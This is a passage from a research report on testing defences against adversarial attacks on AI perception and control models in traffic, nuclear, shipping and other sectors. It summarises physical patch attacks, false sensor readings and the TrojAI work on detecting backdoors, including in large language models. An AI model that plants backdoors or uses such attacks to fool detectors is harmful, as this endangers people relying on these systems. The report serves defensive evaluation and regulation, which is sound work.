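Even with full access, an attack may fail only because it is weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a check for this. Testers copy the defence, build an adversarial example into the copy, and run the same attack on it. If the attack misses the planted weakness, its failure on the real defence is poor evidence of security. The authority could ask for 20 such copies and require the attack to find the weakness in at least 19. Natural weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones, so an attack that passes this check could still be too weak.

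Simulation covers the complete chain from camera to lane closure, but the simulated drives by Wong and colleagues show two ways such a test can mislead. Their patch for stopping the car worked on one driving program only after they corrected the patch for the simulator's lighting and colours. A tester who skipped the correction would have seen the attack fail and might have credited a defence. Their patch for steering the car fooled the same program's model, but the car stayed in its lane until they switched off a GPS-based rule. That rule alone made the steering attack impossible in at least 30% of the locations in the simulated town.

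The authority should therefore run each simulated attack with the masking defence on and again with it off. Suppose a radar also detects stopped vehicles. If the lane closes under attack even without the masking, the radar was enough to close it, and the defence has not yet passed.

Testing on real equipment adds the effects of printers, lenses and weather. A fixed camera helps the engineers because they can test the exact view, but it also helps the attacker, whose printed sheet has to work from only one direction.

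Engineers can run some of these tests without putting anyone at risk. Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, ran three kinds of path-prediction model on live data in an Audi Q8 at three junctions, without letting them control the car. Without an attack, all three had errors below 0.08 metres. Under an attack using projected gradient descent, the predicted end point was wrong by up to about 8 metres. The models' accuracy without an attack would not have revealed which model the attack would affect most. The attack directly changed the numbers that describe the car's surroundings, so the experiment does not show that a physical object could cause the same error.

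Independent attackers matter partly because developers can prepare for a known test. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, publishes its procedures in advance. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that a developer could tune a system to react to the standard dummies but not to pedestrians in different clothes. Developers could likewise tune a defence to a fixed list of attacks. The authority should let outside teams choose their own attacks, give them the complete code and pay them whether or not they succeed. If a team breaks the defence within the threat model, the developers repair it and return to step 2.

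Limited deployment mostly measures a defence's side effects, such as false alarms, since few attackers, if any, are likely to appear. A network that makes one decision a second makes about 2.6 million a month. If the authority accepts one false lane closure per camera per month, the false alarm rate must stay below about 0.00004%. Requiring several detections in a row makes this easier to achieve but delays real closures.

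After that, every retrained network may have new weaknesses. The authority can repeat the white-box tests automatically at each update and the outdoor tests after larger changes. As the first section described, the fast repairs that Dai and colleagues want conflict with the integration tests that the readiness ladder requires after every repair. A fallback would ease this conflict. When someone publishes a working attack, staff could watch the camera pictures themselves until the repaired version passes those tests. A driverless car has nobody to take over, so it would have to slow down or stop using the affected function.

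### What 299 failed attacks prove

Suppose that testers try 299 attacks on the real camera and none succeeds. If each attack has a success probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. For $p$ = 1% and $n$ = 299, this is 4.95%. A success rate of 1% or more would therefore produce such a clean result less than one time in 20, and the testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. The number of trials needed to support any other limit is

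$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Testers need 299 trials with no successful attack to support a 1% limit on the attack success rate, and almost 3,000 to support a 0.1% limit. If one attack succeeds, they need 473 trials to support the 1% limit.

The calculation assumes that each trial provides new information. Suppose the testers printed 13 sheets and tried each in 23 combinations of weather, light and position, which also makes 299 trials. If success depends almost entirely on the design of the sheet, they have tested only 13 cases. Thirteen failures in a row support a much weaker limit of about 21%.

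A bigger problem is that the 1% applies only to attacks like those in the test. Suppose there are 1,000 plausible designs for the sheet, of which one always works and the rest never do. If the testers draw a design at random for each trial, they have a 74% chance of never drawing the one that works. They would be correct to conclude that the average success rate is below 1%, because it is 0.1%, but an attacker who finds the working design would succeed every time.

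Limiting attacks to a 1% success rate also offers little protection against an attacker who can practise in private. If each new design has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who tries 299 designs has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works.

*The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) concludes that a defence is trustworthy only if someone has evaluated it against an optimal attacker. Testers can rarely know that their attacker is optimal, so they can aim for this standard but rarely confirm that they have met it. Testing against a weaker attacker is still useful for comparing defences and catching ordinary failures, but the report should state how the testers chose the attacks.

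### Certificates, bounties and repeated tests

A certificate lets testers measure a defence's reliability without guessing which design an attacker will choose. For a masking defence, they check whether the network recognises the vehicle under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, this takes up to 666 classifications per picture. If all of 299 independently chosen pictures of stopped vehicles meet this condition, the testers can be 95% confident that at least 99% of similar pictures do too. In any picture that meets the condition, no sheet within the limit can defeat the defence, whatever is printed on it.

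The camera would struggle to meet this condition. The back of a van measures roughly 2 metres by 2, so a sheet 60 centimetres square covers about 9% of it. Even if the van fills a picture 224 pixels wide, masks placed in six positions across and six down would have to be about 93 pixels wide, and two of them could hide a third of the picture. On this van, the 2% patch in PatchCleanser's published result would be a sheet only 28 centimetres square. An attacker can also wait for fog or darkness, so the authority needs a separate result for each set of viewing conditions rather than a yearly average.

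When a certificate cannot be obtained, a bounty can attract people who look for attacks outside the tested set. If a serious attempt costs a team €10,000 and the authority offers €50,000 for a working attack, a team that expects more than a 20% chance of success has a financial reason to try. If nobody claims the money, skilled teams either thought their chances were lower or never heard of the offer. An unclaimed bounty does not measure how often attacks succeed, but it is stronger evidence if the authority can show that capable teams took part.

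Testing by several independent teams is better than one large test by a single team. If each team has a 60% chance of finding an existing weakness, three teams will all miss it only 6.4% of the time, provided they work differently. Teams that run the same standard attack software will probably miss the same weaknesses.

The overlap between teams also gives a rough estimate of how many weaknesses they missed. Suppose one team finds six weaknesses and another finds five, with three in common. The second team found half of the first team's six, so it probably finds about half of all weaknesses, which suggests a total of about ten. Together the teams found eight, so about two remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Both teams find the easy weaknesses, which makes the estimate too low.

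### Safety cases and deliberate failures

Someone has to combine this evidence into a decision, and safety engineers usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The website Connected Automated Driving lists the parts of a safety case as claims, arguments and supporting evidence. The main claim about the camera could be that the lane closes within 30 seconds after a vehicle stops. The argument would divide this into smaller claims, for example that the network recognises the vehicle, that the control system responds, and that staff notice a broken camera. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, such as test results or maintenance records.

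Traditional safety cases rely heavily on failure rates. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) lists the rates associated with ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic safety in cars. At the strictest level, the probability of failure is $10^{-8}$ per hour. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34,000 years for one camera. Engineers instead calculate such rates from component data and the use of backups. If a camera and a radar each miss one stopped vehicle in 1,000, and the misses are independent, both miss the same vehicle only once in a million.

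This argument fails against an attacker for several reasons. Someone who can fool both sensors can make them fail together, as the false lidar points that matched the camera image did in the earlier section on distance sensors. A sheet that fools one camera may also fool all 500 that run the same network, whereas a random fault usually affects one camera at a time. Past attack rates are also a poor guide to future ones. Even after ten years without an attack, the authority would have little basis for estimating how many to expect in the week after someone posts a working design online.

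A safety case can still cover attacks if it replaces the failure rate with a conditional claim. For the camera, the claim might be that if an attacker who knows the whole design attaches one sheet up to 60 centimetres square, the lane still closes within 30 seconds. White-box tests, certificates and independent attackers provide evidence for such a claim. The case also needs to show what would limit the harm if the claim is wrong, such as a lower speed limit or a patrol every few minutes. It should also list the events that cancel it, including a new network, a new camera or a published attack that works.

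### What the standards and laws require

| Document | Demands adversarial tests? | Names a method? | Sets a pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022), on safe intended functions in cars | No, security threats are outside its scope | Not for attacks | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on AI safety in cars | No fixed attack test | No required one | No, developers set their own criteria |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), on car cybersecurity | Security tests according to risk, not specific to machine learning | General ones, such as penetration testing | No |
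| UN Regulation 155, on car cybersecurity | "Appropriate and sufficient" security tests, not specific to machine learning | No | No number; the approval authority decides |
| UN rules on automated driving (2026) | Summaries of the rules list none | Simulation, track and road tests | No single one |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Protection against adversarial examples where appropriate, but no specified test | No | No |
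| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | No, it is a voluntary taxonomy | Describes many attacks and defences | No |

The car standards leave a gap around physical attacks on perception, such as stickers. ISO 21448 deals with functions that are unsafe even when nothing is broken, so it covers a camera blinded by glare but not one fooled by an attacker. ISO/SAE 21434 does cover deliberate attacks and rates them by the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment they need. This is a good basis for a conditional claim, but the standard was written for electronics and software, and a poster beside the road alters neither. UN Regulation 155 has a similar focus. In its annex of example threats, the closest to a physical attack on perception is a magnet that disturbs a gearbox sensor. A manufacturer could include adversarial examples in the risk analysis under ISO/SAE 21434 or Regulation 155, but neither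 describes how to test for them.

The newest rules leave even more to argument. A UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It consists of a global technical regulation and a linked approval rule, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) identifies as UN Regulation 185. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that their simulations and tests are credible, submit a safety case and report serious events in service. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said at a March meeting that the drafts relied more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the draft did not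 prescribe a single performance figure.

This flexibility is useful because a fixed attack test would soon be out of date. But it also lets a manufacturer submit a well-organised safety case without testing any adaptive attacks, unless the assessor asks for one. Reports from vehicles in service will help only if the vehicle detects that something went wrong. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian may record a normal journey unless it hits someone. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

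Article 15 of the EU AI Act is more explicit about attacks, requiring high-risk systems to have suitable measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples. The motorway camera is probably high-risk, because the Act's list includes safety components in road traffic management. The requirement applies to cars only indirectly. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that the detailed requirements for automated driving come through separate acts under vehicle law.

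Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as road traffic and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so a supplier should check the current consolidated text. The Act also lets the supplier of a traffic camera assess its own system without an outside body, so an authority that wants the independent attackers in step 5 should require them in the purchase contract.

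Tekeste and colleagues describe governance as a layer that gives no direct technical assurance but requires organisations to check and enforce robustness and safety. The UN regulations and the AI Act fit this description. They can force a company to explain how it tested a defence, but someone still has to know what makes a good test, which public research programmes have tried to work out.

### GARD's tools and test scenes

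DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) until about 2024. According to budget documents quoted in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), earlier defences were brittle because they focused on individual attacks and were weakly tested. The programme passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, described the programme's defences as state of the art, but the article gives no test results.

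The public products are mainly for testing. DARPA's *GARD* lists Armory, a platform for repeatable tests, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences. It also lists a set of photographs for testing physical patches and a collection of deliberately simple defences for practising attacks. The authority could use most of these in steps 2 and 3.

Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* gives results for patches in simulated street scenes. The scores are mean average precision, where 1 is perfect.

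| Test scenes | No attack | Patch attack |
|---|---|---|
| Street level, colour camera | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Street level, colour and depth | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Street level, colour and depth, with JPEG compression as a defence | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Overhead, colour camera | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The overhead scenes are closer to the view from a gantry than the street scenes are, and in them the patch left the detector almost useless. The patch also raised the number of false objects per image from 3.6 to 54, so an attacker could use such a patch to close lanes as well as to hide a van. Each test used only 15 to 20 items, and JPEG compression is a simple baseline, not the best defence that GARD produced.

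Armory gives no result for JPEG compression against this patch with a colour camera alone, because its version of the defence is not fully differentiable. Athalye and colleagues published a way round this problem in 2018. Without the missing result, a buyer cannot tell whether JPEG compression helps a colour camera alone against the stronger of the two attacks.

### TrojAI's hidden tests for backdoors

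IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, concentrated on backdoors in its TrojAI programme. In the tests that Majurski, Juba and colleagues describe, research teams submitted programs to detect whether a finished model contained a backdoor, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had never seen. This is much better than letting inventors choose their own test, and it is the closest precedent for step 5.

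*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches to detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in a model's internal numbers. It is fast but works less well as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off the backdoor. It takes far more computing but was arguably the most successful method in the competition.

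The hidden tests showed that detectors easily overfit to the conditions of one round. Many still worked on a different network design but were extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate or the length of training. Methods for images often needed a lot of work before they could handle text. Detectors also raised false alarms on clean models, because some of these models had learned accidental shortcuts that behave much like a planted backdoor.

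Detectors that do well in an official test can do much worse on backdoors the test excludes. In a round on large language models, the official test included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, and four detectors separated poisoned from clean models perfectly. The evaluators then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst were close to random guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors had made little difference. Detection scores fell by a median of less than 0.05, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

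Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that a perfect score can depend on which attacks the organisers allow. A less reliable backdoor is still dangerous if the attacker can try repeatedly.

Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem, and that nobody can be certain a repaired model is clean. For the camera, this favours training a new network from trusted data over repairing a suspect one. Reese and colleagues also recommend that a dedicated red team (a group that attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses) or a certification body test models before critical use.

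### SABER and attacks in the field

DARPA's current programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is building a red team to carry out outdoor attacks on autonomous ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA's *SABER* states that researchers have usually tested attacks under well-controlled conditions, that nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings, and that the risks to military systems in use therefore remain largely unknown.

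Its plan resembles steps 4 and 5. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team has to consider effects on several sensors, including cameras and lidar on the ground vehicle and colour and thermal cameras on the drone. The team will receive different amounts of information about its targets so that the organisers can measure how much inside knowledge helps an attacker. Few published vehicle tests have varied how much the attacker knows. AFCEA, a military communications association, describes four months of planning followed by a nine-month stage with four exercises, in which the teams set baselines for attackers and defenders and test ground vehicles repeatedly.

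SABER has no public results yet. The software company Kitware (2026) announced its two-year contract for the programme only in May 2026, so the main findings may not arrive before 2028, and the military may keep some of them secret. A civilian road authority that wants to install its camera defence sooner would have to pay people to test it by attacking it.

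## Which sectors have the largest gap

Among nine sectors, the armed forces have the largest gap between the harm an attack on a model could do and the published evidence that a defence would stop it. Nuclear power has just as little evidence, but few plants let a model influence safety, so the present risk is much smaller. Researchers have tested defences for cars and antivirus products far more, but attackers can also reach these products much more easily.

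### Gap and exposure

The size of the gap in a sector depends on how much harm a failure would cause and how much evidence exists for defences in that setting. Defences for a reactor need stronger evidence than those for a spam filter because a failure would do more harm.

Three more measures describe exposure: how easily an attacker can reach the model, how much the model does without human involvement, and what other safeguards could keep a wrong answer from causing an accident. A sector with untested defences and almost no models in use has a large gap but little exposure. Risk also depends on how many people want to attack the sector's models, which few published sources measure.

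Good results in one sector apply to another only if the models perform similar tasks. A patch defence for traffic cameras might also protect a security camera at a power station. It would not protect a model that predicts coolant flow, because that model has no images to mask.

### Where nuclear plants use models

In *Resilient Machine Learning*, Khadka, Sthapit and colleagues (2024) survey research on attacks and defences in the nuclear industry. They argue that tests should cover both the model and its data, and that systems should keep working during an attack.

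*Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), finds only limited examples of AI in operation at nuclear sites, particularly in support of safety functions, so there is still little to test. ONR and several nuclear companies studied two possible uses, both with models that classify images. In one kind of task, a model looks for defects in radiographs of components. In some of these cases, other steps in the work partly made up for the model's mistakes.

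*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for ONR, lists more ambitious possibilities, including detecting intruders, moving nuclear material in autonomous vehicles, predicting when parts need maintenance and optimising some control settings. Many proposals concern design and maintenance, where people may find it easier to check a model's output before anyone acts on it.

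An attacker usually has to get into a protected site or network first, but malware has entered such sites before. *Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense* (Spirito and Lamb, 2023) mentions spyware at the Gundremmingen plant in Germany and the Kudankulam plant in India, though neither infection directly compromised the main control systems. New equipment may create more ways in. VCDNP's *Data Security Challenges in the Integration of IIoT and AI* (2026) describes how industrial sensors extend a site's connections through Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, mobile networks and satellites.

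### Three false readings in a cooling model

Engineers can simulate coolant flow accurately, but a detailed simulation may take hours. A neural operator is a network that learns from such simulations and produces similar results in milliseconds. This is fast enough to drive a digital twin, a computer model that follows a real plant as it runs.

In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) attacked four neural operators for a heat exchanger of a kind studied for advanced reactors. Each operator predicts pressure and velocity at 3,977 points from 102 numbers, which are the coolant's speed and temperature at the inlet and the heat entering through the wall at 100 positions. On normal inputs, all four had an error of about 1.5%.

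The attack was black-box. It tried many small sets of false readings, combined the most damaging sets and repeated the search, which took about two minutes per attack. Every false reading stayed within the normal physical range. The table shows how often the attack changed the prediction by at least 30% in tests on 310 cases.

| Model | Effective number of sensitive inputs | 1 false reading | 3 false readings | 10 false readings |
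|---|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.0 | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% |
| S-DeepONet | 4.4 | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% |
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% |

Random changes to three readings succeeded only 1% of the time against S-DeepONet, so ordinary sensor noise would be unlikely to reveal the weakness.

The second column explains part of the pattern. If $s_i$ is how strongly the whole prediction reacts to input $i$, the effective number of sensitive inputs is

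$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

For four inputs with sensitivities of 10, 1, 1 and 1, this number is 169/103, or about 1.6, because one input dominates. A low number helps an attacker who can change only a few readings, but the damage also depends on how strongly the output responds to them. POD-DeepONet depends almost entirely on one input, but it builds every prediction from 32 fixed patterns, which limits the size of its errors. S-DeepONet is highly sensitive to four or five inputs and has no such limit.

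These results are good evidence that normal accuracy is a poor guide to security, since the four models were almost equally accurate. They are weaker evidence of danger to a reactor, because Roy and colleagues used simulated data and assumed that the attacker could already falsify sensor readings. A conventional simulation given a false inlet speed would also produce a wrong answer, so part of the error would remain without machine learning.

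The attacks might also be easier to detect than the study suggests. All the successful attacks with one false reading passed a standard check for unusual values. But the heat along the wall follows a smooth curve, and attacks on S-DeepONet with three false readings mostly changed points near the end of that curve. A check that compares neighbouring positions might detect the jump. This check would not help against a false inlet speed or temperature, the only targets of the successful single-reading attacks on the other three models.

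Roy and colleagues suggest training models to spread their sensitivity over more inputs, limiting the models' possible outputs, and protecting the inlet sensors especially well. The first two suggestions, which change the models, are proposals without results, so they fit level 2 on the readiness scale.

### Attacks on a simulated control room

Spirito and Lamb's report for the US Department of Energy describes a more realistic test. A simulator of a pressurised water reactor exchanged live data with a real industrial controller, and learned models detected malfunctions, classified the state of components and forecast their behaviour. The researchers built one version of this control system by hand and another with software that designs models automatically. They carried out 18 attacks, targeting three kinds of model in each version through the training data, the live data and the models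 themselves.

Both versions resisted the attacks about equally well, so neither was inherently more secure. The researchers rated the risks in words and did not measure how often a defence worked. The thesis behind this work, *Cyber-resilience of machine learning-based digital twins for reactor autonomous control systems* (Yockey, 2023), also used a second, fully virtual reactor. These test systems would be a good place to try a defence, because researchers can see what happens to the plant as well as to the model.

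Learned models can also serve as the defence. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (2025) evaluated models for detecting cyberattacks, using operating data from a test loop at Argonne National Laboratory. The attacks targeted the plant's data but were not designed to fool the detectors. The evaluation therefore omits the most important case, an attacker who tries to evade detection. Attacks of that kind broke ten image detectors in 2017.

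### What nuclear regulators ask for

British regulation requires operators to show that they have reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable, but lets them choose how. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wants operators to check the origin of all data, models and software from suppliers, because AI systems are susceptible to adversarial attacks. It does not specify which attacks a system must be tested against or what score it must reach.

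Research for ONR found that there is not yet a suitable way to assure the safety and security of AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but that operators can use AI in many applications if they combine it with other technology. For example, an independent device could keep a pump within safe limits whatever the model recommends. This reduces the harm from an attack but does not make the model more robust.

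Adelard considers it infeasible in most cases to justify models that keep learning during operation, because the operator would have to show that every possible change is safe. A nuclear plant would therefore have trouble using the rapid repairs that Dai and colleagues propose for resilience.

The United States is still working out its requirements for AI in nuclear plants. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reported that the regulator considered existing rules flexible enough for many uses of AI. A review for the NRC nevertheless found possible gaps in 71 regulatory guides and recommended new guidance on data quality, rare events, fail-safe design and the testing of predictions. Washington Technology's *NRC seeks research foundation for AI regulation in nuclear plants* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the commission was looking for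 a contractor to map the cybersecurity risks of AI and the gaps in its own guidance.

The nuclear sector's caution about AI keeps its exposure low, but has also given operators little reason to pay for tests of defences. This could change quickly. Roy and colleagues cite US federal plans to deploy AI in nuclear infrastructure in as little as 30 months.

### Ships that check one sensor against another

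Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) tested a defence for shipping more directly in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, using data from an uncrewed boat operated by the University of Plymouth. A person on shore controls such a vessel using cameras, radar and AIS, a radio system through which ships broadcast their identity, position and size. AIS messages have no protection against forgery, so an attacker can report a ship that does not exist.

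Separate models detected objects in the camera picture, on the radar screen and on the AIS display. The defence then asked three things about each object: whether another sensor also detected it, whether the positions agreed, and whether details such as its size matched. It raised or lowered the model's confidence $C_0$ after each check:

$$C_{\text{final}} = \min\left(1,\; \max\left(0,\; C_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} \delta_k s_k\right)\right)$$

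Here $s_k$ is +1 if the object passes check $k$ and −1 if it fails, and the developer chooses the size of each adjustment $\delta_k$. Suppose there are three checks, each with an adjustment of 0.25, and a model is 70% confident that it has found a boat. If the object fails all three checks, the confidence falls to −5%, which the system sets to zero. If it passes two of the three, the confidence rises to 95%.

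The researchers tried attacks that create false objects. The table gives the mean squared error of the confidence, where zero means the system had no confidence in any false object.

| Attack | Separate models | With the three checks | Reduction | Best other defence tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed changes aimed at radar and AIS models | 0.499 | 0.323 | 35% | 0.195 (JPEG compression) |
| Patch aimed at the camera model | 0.254 | 0.000 | 100% | 0.199 (adversarial training) |
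| 1 false AIS or radar signal | 0.513 | 0.000 | 100% | none |
| 3 false signals | 0.645 | 0.514 | 20% | none |
| 5 false signals | 0.622 | 0.444 | 29% | none |

The checks worked perfectly when the false object appeared on only one sensor. They were much less effective against several false signals, perhaps because false radar and AIS contacts can confirm one another. Simple compression reduced the error from computed changes to the image by 61%, but its results were less consistent and it can erase small, distant boats. The checks also raised the average time from 0.10 to 0.28 seconds.

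Walter and colleagues ran demonstrations at sea, but these figures come from recorded scenes, about 100 for each attack. The attackers did not adapt to the defence, since they optimised their changes against the separate models and never against the final score. An informed attacker could fix a patch to a real object of a suitable size, so that the radar confirms it. The same formula might also help someone hide a boat, because jamming the radar could make a real object fail its checks and lower its confidence score.

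The field data would support a higher level, but level 3 is fairer until someone attacks the complete system. Camera and lidar fusion in cars also looked strong until Hallyburton and colleagues created false lidar points that were consistent with the camera image.

### Medicine

Attackers can target medical models at a hospital, through a supplier or through their training data. A doctor often reviews the result but may not notice a plausible error. The evidence for defences comes mainly from stored images, such as the tissue pictures mentioned earlier.

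US law requires makers of internet-capable medical devices to plan how they will find and fix security flaws and to list their software components. The Food and Drug Administration went further in its January 2025 draft guidance, which lists data poisoning and model evasion as threats to AI devices. The agency asks manufacturers to explain how they protect devices against these threats, but doesn't set a minimum accuracy under attack.

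### Aviation

An airliner has pilots, duplicate instruments and conventional software that engineers have certified in great detail. Learned models have little direct control over the aircraft, so an attacker who fooled one would usually still have to get past several other safeguards. Small drones have fewer safeguards, so an attack like the one described earlier, which feeds a drone false gyroscope readings, can steer it off course.

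In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, covering systems that assist people or work alongside them. Separate European rules require aviation organisations to manage information security risks that could affect safety. Neither the proposal nor the rules specify an adversarial attack that every model must withstand.

### Power grids

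A wrong forecast of electricity demand may only cost money, but a wrong estimate of the network's state could contribute to a blackout. *Keeping critical national infrastructure safe*, from BCS, the British professional body for computing, notes that operators of such infrastructure often see full automation as unattainable. They can still automate single tasks, and each one may add to their exposure to attack.

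*Adversarial machine learning*, another survey (Pelekis, Koutroubas and colleagues, 2025), examines power systems along with cars, healthcare and language models. Researchers have therefore given the grid some attention, but published tests of defences on working power networks are hard to find. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has a tool called Lantern for evaluating attacks, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*.

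Mandatory North American standards cover access to important grid computers, changes to their settings and incident response, but do not require testing machine-learning models against attacks. In December 2025, US and Australian cyber agencies and their partners published voluntary principles for AI in industrial control, which call for human oversight and fail-safe measures.

### Finance

Anyone who applies for a loan or makes a payment can supply an input to a bank's model. But a bank can delay a suspicious payment, limit its size or ask the customer to confirm it. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 55% of AI uses in British finance involved some automated decisions, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

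The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires selected large financial institutions to undergo realistic attack tests on live systems at least every three years. This is stricter than most sectors' rules. But a test team that gets in with a stolen password may never try to fool a fraud model, so a bank that wants the model tested would have to make it an explicit target.

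### Defence

An enemy can paint a vehicle, jam a radio or leave misleading objects where a drone will fly, and has a strong reason to do so. Human control varies between systems, and a commander may have little time to question a model's output.

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is unusually clear that tests must show a weapon works in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. It lets those responsible for each system decide which attacks to test and what failure rate to accept. The public evidence falls far short of this requirement, because SABER has not published results yet and TrojAI tested models rather than weapons in the field.

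### Nine sectors compared

Each measure in the table runs from 1 to 3, and a higher number is worse.

- **Harm:** 1 for mainly money or data, 2 for deaths or injuries that are usually few at a time, and 3 for many deaths or the loss of an essential service.
- **Missing evidence:** 1 if a defence is in service and has faced informed attackers in tests, 2 if someone has tried defences on real equipment or field data, and 3 if the public evidence is weaker.
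- **Access:** 1 if an attacker has to enter a protected site or network, and 3 if almost anyone can supply an input.
- **Autonomy:** 1 if people usually decide, and 3 if the system often acts at once.
- **Weak safeguards:** 1 if independent barriers usually limit the harm, and 3 if there are almost none.

Ties in the gap go to the sector with more exposure, and ties in exposure to the one with the larger gap.

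| Sector | Gap (harm + missing evidence) | Exposure (access + autonomy + weak safeguards) | Rank by gap | Rank by exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Power grids | 3 + 3 = 6 | 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Aviation | 3 + 3 = 6 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Nuclear power | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Medicine | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Driving | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 | 6 | 1 |
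| Shipping | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Finance | 1 + 3 = 4 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Computer security | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 | 9 | 2 |

There is better evidence for driving than for nuclear power because researchers have attacked production cars and tested a lidar defence on a moving vehicle. In computer security, Gmail uses its defence daily, but most of the sector's other defences failed against new kinds of change.

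Weighting exposure more heavily than missing tests moves driving from sixth place to first, computer security from last to second, and nuclear power from fourth to last. This ranking is more useful for preventing attacks in the next year, which should start with systems that attackers can already reach. The other ranking is more useful to someone who will license a reactor in five years and should begin testing its defences now, while a failed test would only cause a delay.

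### How firm the order is

The scores are judgements, and only exposure separates the four sectors tied with a gap of 6, so their order deserves little confidence. The rankings of driving and computer security rest on many experiments, including tests of commercial products. Nuclear power's low exposure is also fairly well supported, at least in Britain, where the regulator reports few deployments.

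The placements of aviation, grids and finance are much less certain because they rest mostly on official rules and a general view of how these sectors work. The evidence for shipping comes from one research group and one boat. Medicine ranges from scheduling programs to insulin pumps, so a single score hides large differences. An insulin pump that adjusts doses by itself would score 3 for autonomy, while a program that only sorts X-rays for a doctor would score 1.

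Driving's harm score is also debatable. One crash usually harms a few people, but a single flaw can affect every car with the same software. Raising the score to 3 for this reason would move driving ahead of medicine in the ranking by gap and keep it first by exposure.

The defence sector ranks near the top either way, but its evidence may be better than it looks because armies keep test results secret. If a classified programme had already shown that a defence against informed attackers works in the field, the sector's score for missing evidence would drop to 1 and its gap to 4. Its gap would then be smaller than those of grids, aviation, nuclear power, medicine and driving, but its exposure would stay the same.
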